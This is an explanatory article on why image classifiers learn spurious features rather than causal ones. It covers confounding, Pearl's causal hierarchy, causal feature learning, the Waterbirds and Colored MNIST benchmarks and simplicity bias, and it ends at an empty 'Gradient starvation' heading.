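# Why representations learned from images can fail to be causal: spurious features, shared confounders and the limits of observational identification

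## What would make a learned image representation causal?

A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this failure with three pictures of cows labelled by Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a shore, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". It labelled the third picture, also taken by the sea, "mammal" but not "cow".

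*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same animals in a thought experiment. Suppose most cows in a training set stand on green pasture and most camels stand in deserts. A neural network can then get most of its training pictures right by answering "cow" to green landscapes and "camel" to beige ones. This counts as a success under ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the training data.

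The network learns a representation, which is a list of numbers that it computes from the pixels and uses to predict the label. These numbers encode features of the picture, such as the outline of the body or the colour of the ground. Both features predict "cow" in the training set, but the ground colour does so for the wrong reason, and explaining why it is wrong requires some causal vocabulary.

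### A graph for the cow on the beach

Four variables are enough to describe how such photographs come about. The region R, which is farmland or desert, influences which animal A is there to photograph and what ground G it stands on. The animal and ground together produce the image X. The causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, is R → A, R → G, A → X and G → X.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of some noise N:

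```
R := N_R
A := f_A(R, N_A)
G := f_G(R, N_G)
X := g(A, G, N_X)
```

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the standard definition, in which the noise terms are independent of one another. Any correlation between animal and ground must therefore come through the arrows. Here it comes through the region, which is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlated although neither causes the other.

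Suppose half the photographs come from farmland and half from desert. On farmland, 90 per cent of the animals are cows and 90 per cent of the backgrounds are grass. In the desert, both figures are 10 per cent. Within each region, animal and background are independent. Among the photographs with grass, the share of cows is then (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5, or 82 per cent. Now suppose somebody lays turf under every animal before taking the photographs. Cows make up 50 per cent of these pictures, the same share as in the full original set, because laying turf doesn't change which animal is there.

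Laying the turf is an intervention, written do(G = grass). In the model, it replaces the equation for G with a constant, which removes the arrow from region to ground and leaves the other equations alone. The 82 per cent is P(cow | grass), the probability of a cow when one observes grass, while the 50 per cent is P(cow | do(grass)), the probability when one lays the grass oneself. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, where open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain. Observational data, meaning data recorded without any intervention, give the 82 per cent directly, but they do not in general give the 50 per cent if the region was not recorded.

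A classifier that relies on grass can fail when the mix of regions changes. Suppose a new collection comes entirely from farmland, some of it by the sea. Cows now appear in 90 per cent of the pictures on grass and 90 per cent of those on sand, so the ground gives no information about the label, and a classifier that reads sand as "camel" is wrong on nine sandy pictures out of ten. The new collection is a different environment, meaning a setting in which some of the equations have changed and others have not. Arjovsky and colleagues define environments this way, as versions of one structural model with one or more equations replaced. They allow only replacements that leave the average label, given its direct causes, unchanged. Real environments are easy to find. Beery and colleagues used 20 fixed automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and treated each location as an environment.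 The region and its species stay the same from camera to camera, while the background differs.

Cows and grass can be associated in a set of images through selection as well as through a shared cause. If picture editors keep cow photographs mainly when they show a meadow, cows and grass will go together in the collection even if they do not go together on farms. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat confounding and selection as the two sources of non-causal association. It is often unclear which is at work. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the cows in pastures to selection, while Kaddour and colleagues attribute the many branches in ImageNet's bird photographs to a hidden confounder, the animal's habitat. The result for a classifier is much the same, since either kind of association can weaken when the data come from somewhere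 else.

### Two meanings of "causal representation"

Researchers use the phrase "causal representation" for two different things. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the related term "causal representation learning" as "fairly broad".

In one usage, a representation is causal if its features cause the label. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) calls a representation non-spurious when it captures features that are sufficient causes of the label. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass is not, however often dogs appear on it. Making this precise requires defining an intervention on a feature, which is difficult because a feature is a function of the pixels and can't change unless they do. One of the paper's example features is whether the product of pixel 125 and pixel 38 falls below 0.01. The paper defines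 do(feature = 1) as changing the pixels so that the feature switches on while the rest of the picture's design stays fixed. This is clear enough when it means adding grass without altering the dog, but for the pixel product it is much harder to say what "the rest" would be.

In the other usage, a representation is causal if its coordinates match the hidden variables behind the image, such as shape, position and lighting. This is what Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues had in mind when they described causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give a current version. Hidden variables Z\*₁, …, Z\*_D follow a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function g\* turns them into pixels, X = g\*(Z\*). The learner sees only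 X and computes its own coordinates Z₁, …, Z_D. It has succeeded if

Z_j = ψ_j(Z\*_π(j)) for every j,

where π is some reordering of the variables and each ψ_j is an invertible function of a single number. In words, every learned coordinate tracks exactly one hidden variable, although the order and the units of measurement may be wrong. A weaker and often more realistic target is to recover the variables in blocks, with everything about the animal in one group of coordinates and everything about the ground in another. Kaddour and colleagues set the bar higher and include the causal graph among the hidden variables and the mechanisms that connect them. Under what assumptions the data fix such coordinates is a question of identifiability, and the assumptions are strong.

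Neither kind of causal representation guarantees the other. A network that outputs a single number for "cow-shaped object present" may capture the feature that drives the label, but it discards the ground, the light and the animal's position. Conversely, if a network recovers body shape and ground as two separate coordinates, a classifier trained on them can still use both. When the shape is ambiguous, as with a distant animal in haze, the ground still improves the guess on the training data. The separation makes it possible to delete the ground coordinate, but someone has to know which coordinate that is and that it should be removed.

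### How the label comes about

The graph for the cow does not yet include a label, and where the label attaches determines which features of the image can be causal. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a simple test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand.

If an annotator looks at the picture and writes down what it shows, the image causes the label (X → Y). Most labels in collections of everyday photographs are presumably of this kind, and so are the outlines that radiologists draw around brain tumours on a scan. The causal features are the ones the annotator responds to, such as the shape of a cow. The grass around the cow is spurious, because it predicts the label only through its correlation with the shape, and repainting it would not change the label. In Wang and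 Jordan's model of this case, an unobserved common cause confounds groups of pixels within the image, but nothing confounds image and label, since the annotator works from the image alone. The causal features together are invariant, meaning that their relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, as long as annotators everywhere apply the same rule. But if annotators call a brown blur a cow because it stands on grass, then the grass *is* a causal feature of the label for those pictures. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to copy the annotation process, which may not match the anatomy.

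The causal direction reverses when what the label names produced the image (Y → X). Castro and colleagues give the example of skin photographs labelled with a biopsy diagnosis. The cancer affects how the lesion looks, but editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result. (If the label were instead a dermatologist's visual judgment of the same photograph as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the image would cause the label.) Predicting a cause from its effect is called anticausal learning, a term from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Strictly speaking, no feature of the image is causal for the label in the biopsy case. A classifier should use the label's effects, which here are the marks the disease leaves.

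Learned image representations can also include spurious features. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a study by Zech and colleagues of a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, as did the frequency of pneumonia, so its position could help predict the disease even though the token is neither a cause nor an effect of it.

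Invariance also takes a different form when the label causes the image. The 2012 paper argues that there is no reason for the mechanism P(X | Y), the way a disease shows up in an image, to change when the disease becomes rarer, whereas P(Y | X) does change. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of patients without it. If half the patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has an 89 per cent chance of having the disease, but if one patient in twenty has it, the chance is 30 per cent. So for a genuine symptom, the probability of the feature given the label can stay the same while the probability of the label given the feature changes, and anyone who calls a feature "invariant" needs to specify which probability they mean.

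The last possibility is that a common cause produced both image and label. Castro and colleagues consider labels extracted from radiology reports. These look like annotations of the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests. To that extent, the disease caused the image and the label by separate routes. Again, no image feature is causal for the label. Under the definition, every feature is now spurious, even the shadow on the lung, because it predicts the report only through the disease. That is no reason to discard it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides, whose range predicts how bright the night will be because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious but also stable and useful. Whether such a feature is invariant depends on whether the common cause keeps acting on image and label in the same way and stays equally frequent. Researchers often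 treat the common-cause case like the anticausal one, which is reasonable if the label is a close stand-in for the common cause, as a biopsy is for cancer.

Researchers can disagree about the direction of causation even in a task as simple as recognizing handwritten digits. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued that the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so recognition is anticausal. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one of the two students objects that the network predicts human annotations, which come after the pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents both positions. They seem compatible because they concern different variables. The intended digit causes the image, and the image causes the recorded annotation. The intended digit and the annotation differ only when the handwriting is bad.

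### Effects of the label are not spurious

On the definitions above, a feature that the label causes is not spurious, but many researchers still call it that. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word altogether and, in a footnote, criticizes recent work for applying it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. In a first round of 65 papers on spurious correlations, Bell and Wang found very few with a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by other standards, such as whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, or whether a human would use it. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

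A symptom is an effect of a disease and often the best evidence for it, so a method that removed every non-causal feature would leave a diagnostic classifier with no evidence to use. But some effects of the label are unreliable, because the mechanism that produces them differs between environments. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on its source, which is a separate question from whether it is unstable, meaning that it changes across environments.

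### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Two artificial test sets appear throughout the literature. In both, the makers chose how the misleading feature relates to the label, so they know the relationship exactly.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and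 test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which provides enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately. The validation set is balanced, which is rare in real projects. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning a method on skewed validation data to be harder and noisier.

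Colored MNIST comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who made it to test invariant risk minimisation, their method for finding features that are stable across environments. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
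3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A rule that classifies by the digit's shape is right 75 per cent of the time in every environment, so shape is the invariant feature. A rule that classifies by colour is right 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. A learner that minimises training error alone tends to favour colour because it is more accurate than shape in training.

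Arjovsky and colleagues call the colour spurious, but step 3 computes it from the final label, so it is an effect of the label whose mechanism changes between environments. Waterbirds is similar. In nature, habitat may be a common cause of which bird is present and its background, but Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the kind of bird. Neither dataset contains a hidden common cause of the label and the misleading feature. A method that scores well on them has handled an unstable correlation, but its score is at best indirect evidence about how it would handle a confounder.

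## Why can observational data not tell a cause from a confounded feature?

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives a simple example with a hidden confounder, which Waterbirds and Colored MNIST lack. Each image is black and white and contains a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. The image is followed by a behaviour T, such as a neuron firing above some rate, which either occurs (T = 1) or does not (T = 0).

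Two hidden fair coins, H1 and H2, determine the bars. If H1 lands heads, a vertical bar appears at a random position, and if H2 lands heads, a horizontal bar appears. T depends on the horizontal bar in the image and also directly on the coin H1. With illustrative numbers, the model is:

```
v := 1 if H1 is heads, otherwise 0     (vertical bar)
h := 1 if H2 is heads, otherwise 0     (horizontal bar)
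P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5·h + 0.3·H1        (H1 counts as 1 for heads, 0 for tails)
```

Someone who records only images and behaviour will find that T = 1 after 10 per cent of images with no bars, 40 per cent with only a vertical bar, 60 per cent with only a horizontal bar and 90 per cent with both. Both bars help predict T. For instance, T = 1 after 65 per cent of images with a vertical bar and 35 per cent of images without one.

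### Three models with the same data

Now an experimenter edits a vertical bar into an image that has none. The coin H1 has already landed and the edit does not turn it over, so the probability of T stays where it was. Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for a manipulation that changes the pixels to those of image i and leaves all hidden variables alone. Its average result weights both outcomes of the coin by their probabilities:

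P(T = 1 | man(I = i)) = Σ_c P(T = 1 | I = i, H1 = c) × P(H1 = c)

For an image without a horizontal bar, this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. For an image with one, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Adding or removing a vertical bar changes neither value, so the horizontal bar is a causal feature and the vertical bar is spurious.

But a different model produces the same data, with every combination of image and behaviour exactly as frequent as before. H1 now influences T only through the image, and T occurs with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on which bars the image shows. In this model, editing in a vertical bar raises the probability of T from 0.1 to 0.4, or from 0.6 to 0.9, so the vertical bar is a cause of T. At the other extreme, T could depend on the two coins alone. Editing the image would then have no effect on T, which would occur half the time whatever image the experimenter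 showed.

| Bars in the image | T = 1 in the recorded data | After editing, if the horizontal bar and H1 cause T | After editing, if the image alone causes T | After editing, if the coins alone cause T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A larger sample does not help, because all three models imply the same distribution of recorded data. Other models also fit, because the bar and the coin could split the 0.3, with the bar adding a and the coin adding 0.3 − a. Any a from −0.1 to 0.4 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1. So even assuming the additive form, adding a vertical bar could make T less likely by 10 percentage points or more likely by 40, and the recorded data would look the same.

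The formula for the manipulation requires the probability of T for an image with a vertical bar when H1 is tails, but that combination never occurs unless somebody edits an image. Even if vertical bars did sometimes appear with tails, the data would not distinguish those images from the ones with heads, because nobody records the coin.

Recording the hidden variable can solve the problem. In the earlier example, 82 per cent of photographs with grass showed a cow, but only 50 per cent did when turf was laid everywhere. If the photographer notes the region, we can calculate the share of grass photographs that show a cow in each region (90 and 10 per cent), then average these shares, weighting each by its region's share of all photographs: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This method, called adjustment, requires that the confounder was recorded and that both types of ground occur in each region.

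### Pearl's hierarchy

The bars are an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer, seeing, asks how likely Y is given that we observe X. Supervised learning, including ordinary image classification, belongs here. The second, doing, asks how likely Y would be if we set X ourselves. The third, imagining, asks what would have happened if X had been different, given what did happen.

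Observational data can suggest the opposite of what an intervention would show. In one invented population, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. The drug looks good because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all have a natural resistance to the disease.

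Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers on a lower layer do not determine the answers on a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions when the lower layer is seeing and the higher one is doing, because for every structural causal model there is another that yields the same observations but different results of interventions. If the observed variables depend on each other, this second model can have a single hidden variable that drives all of them, much as the coins alone can drive both image and behaviour in the bars example.

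One variable can affect another even if the two are independent in the data. In another example from the same chapter, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated. These data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing. They also fit one in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 50 to 75 per cent, but hidden traits determine who takes the treatment and mask its benefit. So a feature uncorrelated with the label in a set of images may still be a cause of it.

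Later work has made the result more general and more precise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a version in which the exceptions are "meager", meaning small in a topological sense that does not require assigning probabilities to models. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the difference between layers as the number of additional bits needed to specify the higher-layer answers once the lower-layer ones are known. The theorem remains a standard reference for the claim that observations underdetermine the effects of interventions, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites it for this.

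Causal inference from observations is still possible, but Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it requires assumptions from outside the data, often in the form of a causal graph. If the graph is known and no confounder is hidden, observations determine the effect of every intervention on the recorded variables. With a hidden confounder, even the correct graph may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X causes Y and a hidden variable influences both. The two models have the same graph and the same observational data, but setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

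### What carries over to a new environment

For a classifier, the distinction matters when the environment changes. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, describe an image X and its label Y with two equations:

```
X := f_X(U_X, U_XY)
Y := f_Y(X, U_XY)
```

U_X stands for nuisance factors such as the background. U_XY, which they call the concept vector, stands for hidden factors that influence both the image and the label. A new environment may change f_X and the distribution of U_X, for example by showing waterbirds on land instead of on water. The labelling rule f_Y and the distribution of U_XY stay the same. With an asterisk for the new environment, they state three propositions:

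1. P\*(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). The relation that an ordinary classifier learns does not carry over.
2. P\*(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | do(X)). The effect of the image on the label does carry over.
3. P(Y | do(X)) is not identifiable from the graph and P(X, Y), meaning that these do not fix it uniquely.

The bars model illustrates all three. Suppose that in a new environment, a coin flip independent of H1 determines whether an image has a vertical bar. A vertical bar then gives no information about H1, so T occurs after 25 per cent of images without a horizontal bar and 75 per cent of images with one. The old probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are now wrong for every kind of image. Editing the image gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 in both environments, because a manipulation overrides the process that normally produces the image. But the old data do not determine these two probabilities, since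 the other models in the table fit those data equally well.

The first proposition holds in general but not for every change to f_X. For instance, moving all the vertical bars to the left half of the image leaves the probability of T the same for every image that still occurs. The second proposition holds only if the distribution of U_XY stays fixed. If the new environment used a biased H1 that landed heads 80 per cent of the time, the results of editing would rise to 0.34 and 0.84. A similar shift can occur in practice when a disease is more common in one hospital than in another. Even when P(Y | do(X)) is invariant, it is not necessarily the best possible predictor in the new environment. Mao and colleagues use P(Y | do(X)) as a surrogate for P\*(Y | X), and they add three assumptions under which it can be identified from a single data set.

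### One experiment for each class of images

Experiments can identify causal features when observation cannot, but running one on every possible image is infeasible because even a 10 × 10 black-and-white image can take 2^100 forms. Chalupka and colleagues show that observational data can reduce the number of experiments needed. They assume that T comes after the image and that the image does not depict T, which excludes anticausal cases such as skin photographs with biopsy labels.

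*Visual Causal Feature Learning* groups images in two ways. An *observational class* contains all images with the same P(T | I), and a *causal class* contains all images with the same P(T | man(I)). The bars model has four observational classes, one for each kind of image, and two causal classes, with and without a horizontal bar. The causal feature, or "visual cause", identifies an image's causal class. The "spurious correlate", here the vertical bar, distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class. Together, the two features contain everything in the image that helps to predict T.

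Whether something is a visual cause depends on the behaviour in question. Moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, but it may well change whether someone who looks at it packs an umbrella.

The Causal Coarsening Theorem connects the two groupings. Among all models of this form with a given set of observational classes, almost all have causal classes that are unions of those observational classes. In other words, images that are equally predictive of T almost always have equal effects on T. It is then enough to proceed as follows:

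1. Sort the recorded images into observational classes.
2. Pick one image from each class and find P(T | man(I)) for it by experiment.
3. Give every other image in the class the same value.
4. Train a network to predict these values from the pixels.

In the bars example, this means four experiments, which are still necessary. Under the theorem, all images with only a vertical bar have the same effect, as they do in each of the three models above. But the theorem does not establish whether that effect equals the effect of an image without bars, and the answer differs between the models.

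The "almost all" comes from the proof. If we fix how T depends on the image and the hidden variables, and how often each hidden state occurs, then every image has a definite effect. Two images with different effects can fall into the same observational class only if the probabilities with which the hidden states produce each image satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

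Exceptions are easy to construct, though. If T instead occurs with probability 0.5 for both kinds of single-bar image, and the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 stay the same, then images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar share an observational class. But the effect of the vertical-bar images is (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3, and that of the horizontal-bar images is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7. An experimenter who tests one image and applies the result to the whole class will assign the wrong effect to half of it.

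An exact tie like this has probability zero if the numbers come from a smooth distribution, but symmetry or design can produce one. Chalupka and colleagues describe the vertical bar as being as strongly correlated with T as the horizontal one. Taken literally, that would make their example one of the exceptions. Near-ties matter more in practice. If the two probabilities were 0.500 and 0.501, the theorem would hold, but telling the classes apart would take an enormous sample.

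Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, note in a footnote that results of this kind matter only to those who accept Lebesgue measure as the distribution over possible models. Their main criticism is that exact equality is the wrong rule for grouping. In their invented example, 69.8 per cent of Marlboro smokers and 70.2 per cent of other smokers die in their seventies or eighties. The method would keep the two groups apart, although for most purposes they are the same. Kinney and Watson would merge values of a cause when doing so does not lower the decision-maker's expected utility. The problem is likely to be severe for photographs, because estimates of P(T | I) will differ at least slightly from one picture to the next, and almost every picture would then need its own experiment if classes were exact.

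Separating the two features also does not remove all confounding. Chalupka and colleagues consider images that are either all black or all white, with a hidden variable that influences both the shade and T. There are two observational classes and two causal classes, so there is no spurious correlate to discard. Yet P(T | shade) differs from P(T | do(shade)), because the shade both causes T and carries information about the hidden variable. A representation can therefore contain only causal features and still lead to wrong estimates of how strong their effects are.

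They tested the procedure on simulated images from the bars model, in an experiment called GRATING. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units first learned the causal values obtained through the theorem. For a given image, a search procedure then looked for the most similar image that the network placed in the other causal class. Ideally, this would add or remove a horizontal bar and change nothing else. In the first round, almost 40 per cent of the altered images failed to have the intended effect on T. They added the altered images to the training data with their true causal values, retrained the network and repeated the search. By the twentieth round, the error had fallen to about 6 per cent, and the procedure changed horizontal bars but not vertical ones.

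Hidden confounding cannot explain the 40 per cent error, because the network had learned from correct causal values. But it had learned them only for images that the bars model produces naturally, and the search procedure led it to other kinds of images.

### Labels from people who see only the image

Confounding may not be a problem in ordinary image collections. An annotator who labels a photograph sees only the photograph, so a hidden variable can influence the label only through the image. Chalupka and colleagues accept this point and call MNIST and any other standard vision data set "already causal data", since people assign the labels in an experimental setting. Wang and Jordan's model of annotation rests on the same assumption. If it holds, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), and an ordinary classifier estimates the right quantity.

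Mao and colleagues also have human annotators in mind, but their graph includes an arrow from the concept vector to the label that bypasses the image. They justify it by saying that the annotator understands the concept of a waterbird. This is not convincing, because a confounder has to vary from picture to picture and an annotator's idea of a waterbird stays the same. The extra arrow makes sense if the annotator knows something about a particular picture that the pixels do not show, such as where it was taken or what the caption said. It also makes sense for labels from radiology reports that draw on blood tests.

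The objection therefore holds for many collections of everyday photographs, and the third proposition does not apply to them. In the cow example, the hidden region connects the animal with the ground within the image, but it does not connect the image with the label. Classifiers trained on such photographs still fail on cows at the beach.

### Combinations that the data do not contain

These failures can arise because, although P(Y | X) is the right quantity, the data determine it only for the kinds of images they contain. In Wang and Jordan's formulation, an estimate of P(Y | X) is compatible with the data if multiplying it by the density of images, p(x), gives the joint density p(x, y). Any estimate meets this condition where p(x) is zero, which is almost everywhere, because natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

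Take a collection in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Let s be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let g be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. In every photograph s = g, so the rule

score for "cow" = s + α·(g − s)

gives the same score for any value of α. With α = 0 the classifier uses only the shape, with α = 1 it uses only the ground, and with α = 0.5 it averages the two. All of these classifiers are perfect on the training data and on any test data from the same source. For a cow on a beach, where s = 1 and g = 0, their scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The annotator would call the animal a cow without hesitation, but nobody has asked.

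To evaluate a feature from observational data, Wang and Jordan require, among other things, that every combination of values of the pixels it uses can occur. A few pixels that lie far apart may meet this condition, but a whole image does not. They see this failure as the reason fitting a neural network directly to images can pick up spurious correlations.

The second experiment by Chalupka and colleagues shows the problem in a setting without any confounding. They trained ten networks on MNIST, each to tell one digit from all the others. Each network then altered 1,000 of its training images just enough to change its own classification of them. In each round, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled every altered image, and the majority decided which digit it showed, if any. The networks then trained on these new labels as well. Over successive rounds, the alterations fooled people more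 often. They also became larger, because turning a 9 into something people accept as a 0 requires changing whole strokes. Correct labels for natural digits had not been enough for the networks to learn which features people respond to.

Hidden confounding and missing combinations can look the same from outside, since in both cases a classifier relies on a feature that lets it down elsewhere. They differ in what the data leave open and in what would settle it:

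| | Hidden confounder of image and label | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Vertical bars and the coin H1 | No cows on beaches, labels from annotators |
| What the data leave open | The effect of images that do occur | The label of images that do not occur |
| Is P(Y \| X) the causal quantity? | No | Yes, wherever images occur |
| More data from the same source | No help | No help |
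| What would settle it | Editing images and observing the result, or recording the confounder | Labelled pictures of the missing combinations, whether found or edited |

In the bars model, all four kinds of image are common, and a million more images with vertical bars would not reduce the uncertainty about the bars' effect. In the cow example, a single beach photograph labeled "cow" rules out the classifier that uses only the ground. The cow may have been photographed there or pasted in, as long as the annotator labels the picture in the usual way.

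A single dataset can have both problems. If radiologists who also saw blood tests labeled the chest X-rays, a hidden variable may confound image and label. And if one hospital sent only X-rays of patients with pneumonia, no healthy patient's X-ray in the data has that hospital's markings.

Datasets often contain a small share of images in which the causal feature and the confounded feature disagree. In the Waterbirds training set, 5 per cent of the waterbirds are on land and 5 per cent of the landbirds are on water. A classifier that relies on the background gets all of these wrong, so the data can distinguish it from one that relies on the bird, but only through about 5 per cent of the images. Whether a network learns from so few exceptions depends on how it is trained, since the data already contain the information it needs.

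## Why do trained networks rely on spurious features?

Ordinary training often makes poor use of the few images that contradict a spurious feature, such as those of waterbirds on land. This happens partly because minimising average error rewards every feature that helps to predict the label, and partly because networks learn some features much sooner than others. Neither cause depends on why a feature predicts the label, so we can also learn something about confounded features from experiments with artificial correlations.

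### What an ideal learner would do

If we pool the two training environments of Colored MNIST in equal parts, the digit's shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of images and the colour in 85 per cent. Suppose the two labels are equally common. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so each multiplies the odds of a label by its own factor:

```
shape:   0.75 / 0.25 = 3
colour:  0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7
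```

When the shape and the colour both point to label 1, the odds are 17 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. When the shape points to 0 and the colour to 1, the odds still favour 1, by 5.7/3 or about 1.9 to 1 (65 per cent). The best possible classifier for these data therefore follows the colour in every image, so more data or a better optimiser would not stop it from failing in the test environment, where the colours are mostly reversed.

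A less noisy causal feature reduces the problem. If shape agreed with the label in 90 per cent of images, the ideal classifier would follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed. Colour would still affect the classifier's confidence, which would be 98 per cent when the two features agreed and 61 per cent when they disagreed. Colour would add no information only if shape determined the label exactly.

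Many standard tasks are of this last kind, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and the hair in the picture determines it in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used to test recognition of blond hair. An ideal classifier would ignore the background in the first and the person's gender in the second, but trained networks do not. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary network tested on Waterbirds recognised 95 per cent of landbirds on land but only 13 per cent of waterbirds on land. Passing the image features through a frozen block of a language model raised the second figure to just 20 per cent.

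### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using features whose complexity they could count. For a "linear" feature, positive examples have values above 0.1 and negative ones have values below −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs a boundary with four linear pieces. One of their datasets has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own.

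Shuffling a coordinate's values among the test examples breaks its link to the label, which tests whether a trained network uses that coordinate. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 other coordinates had no effect on its predictions and almost none on its confidence. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the linear coordinate was absent.

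The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the vehicles did not change their accuracy. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

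Ignoring the vehicles does not reduce accuracy as long as the digits remain reliable. But in another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, while the complex features, now with seven slabs, were still perfect, so an ideal learner would have made no errors. The networks still relied on the linear feature and got about 5 per cent of test examples wrong, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

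It is less clear how far this applies to photographs, because "simple" has a precise meaning only in constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer. Grass is plausibly a simpler feature than the outline of a cow, but nobody has measured how simple either one is.

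### Gradient starvation

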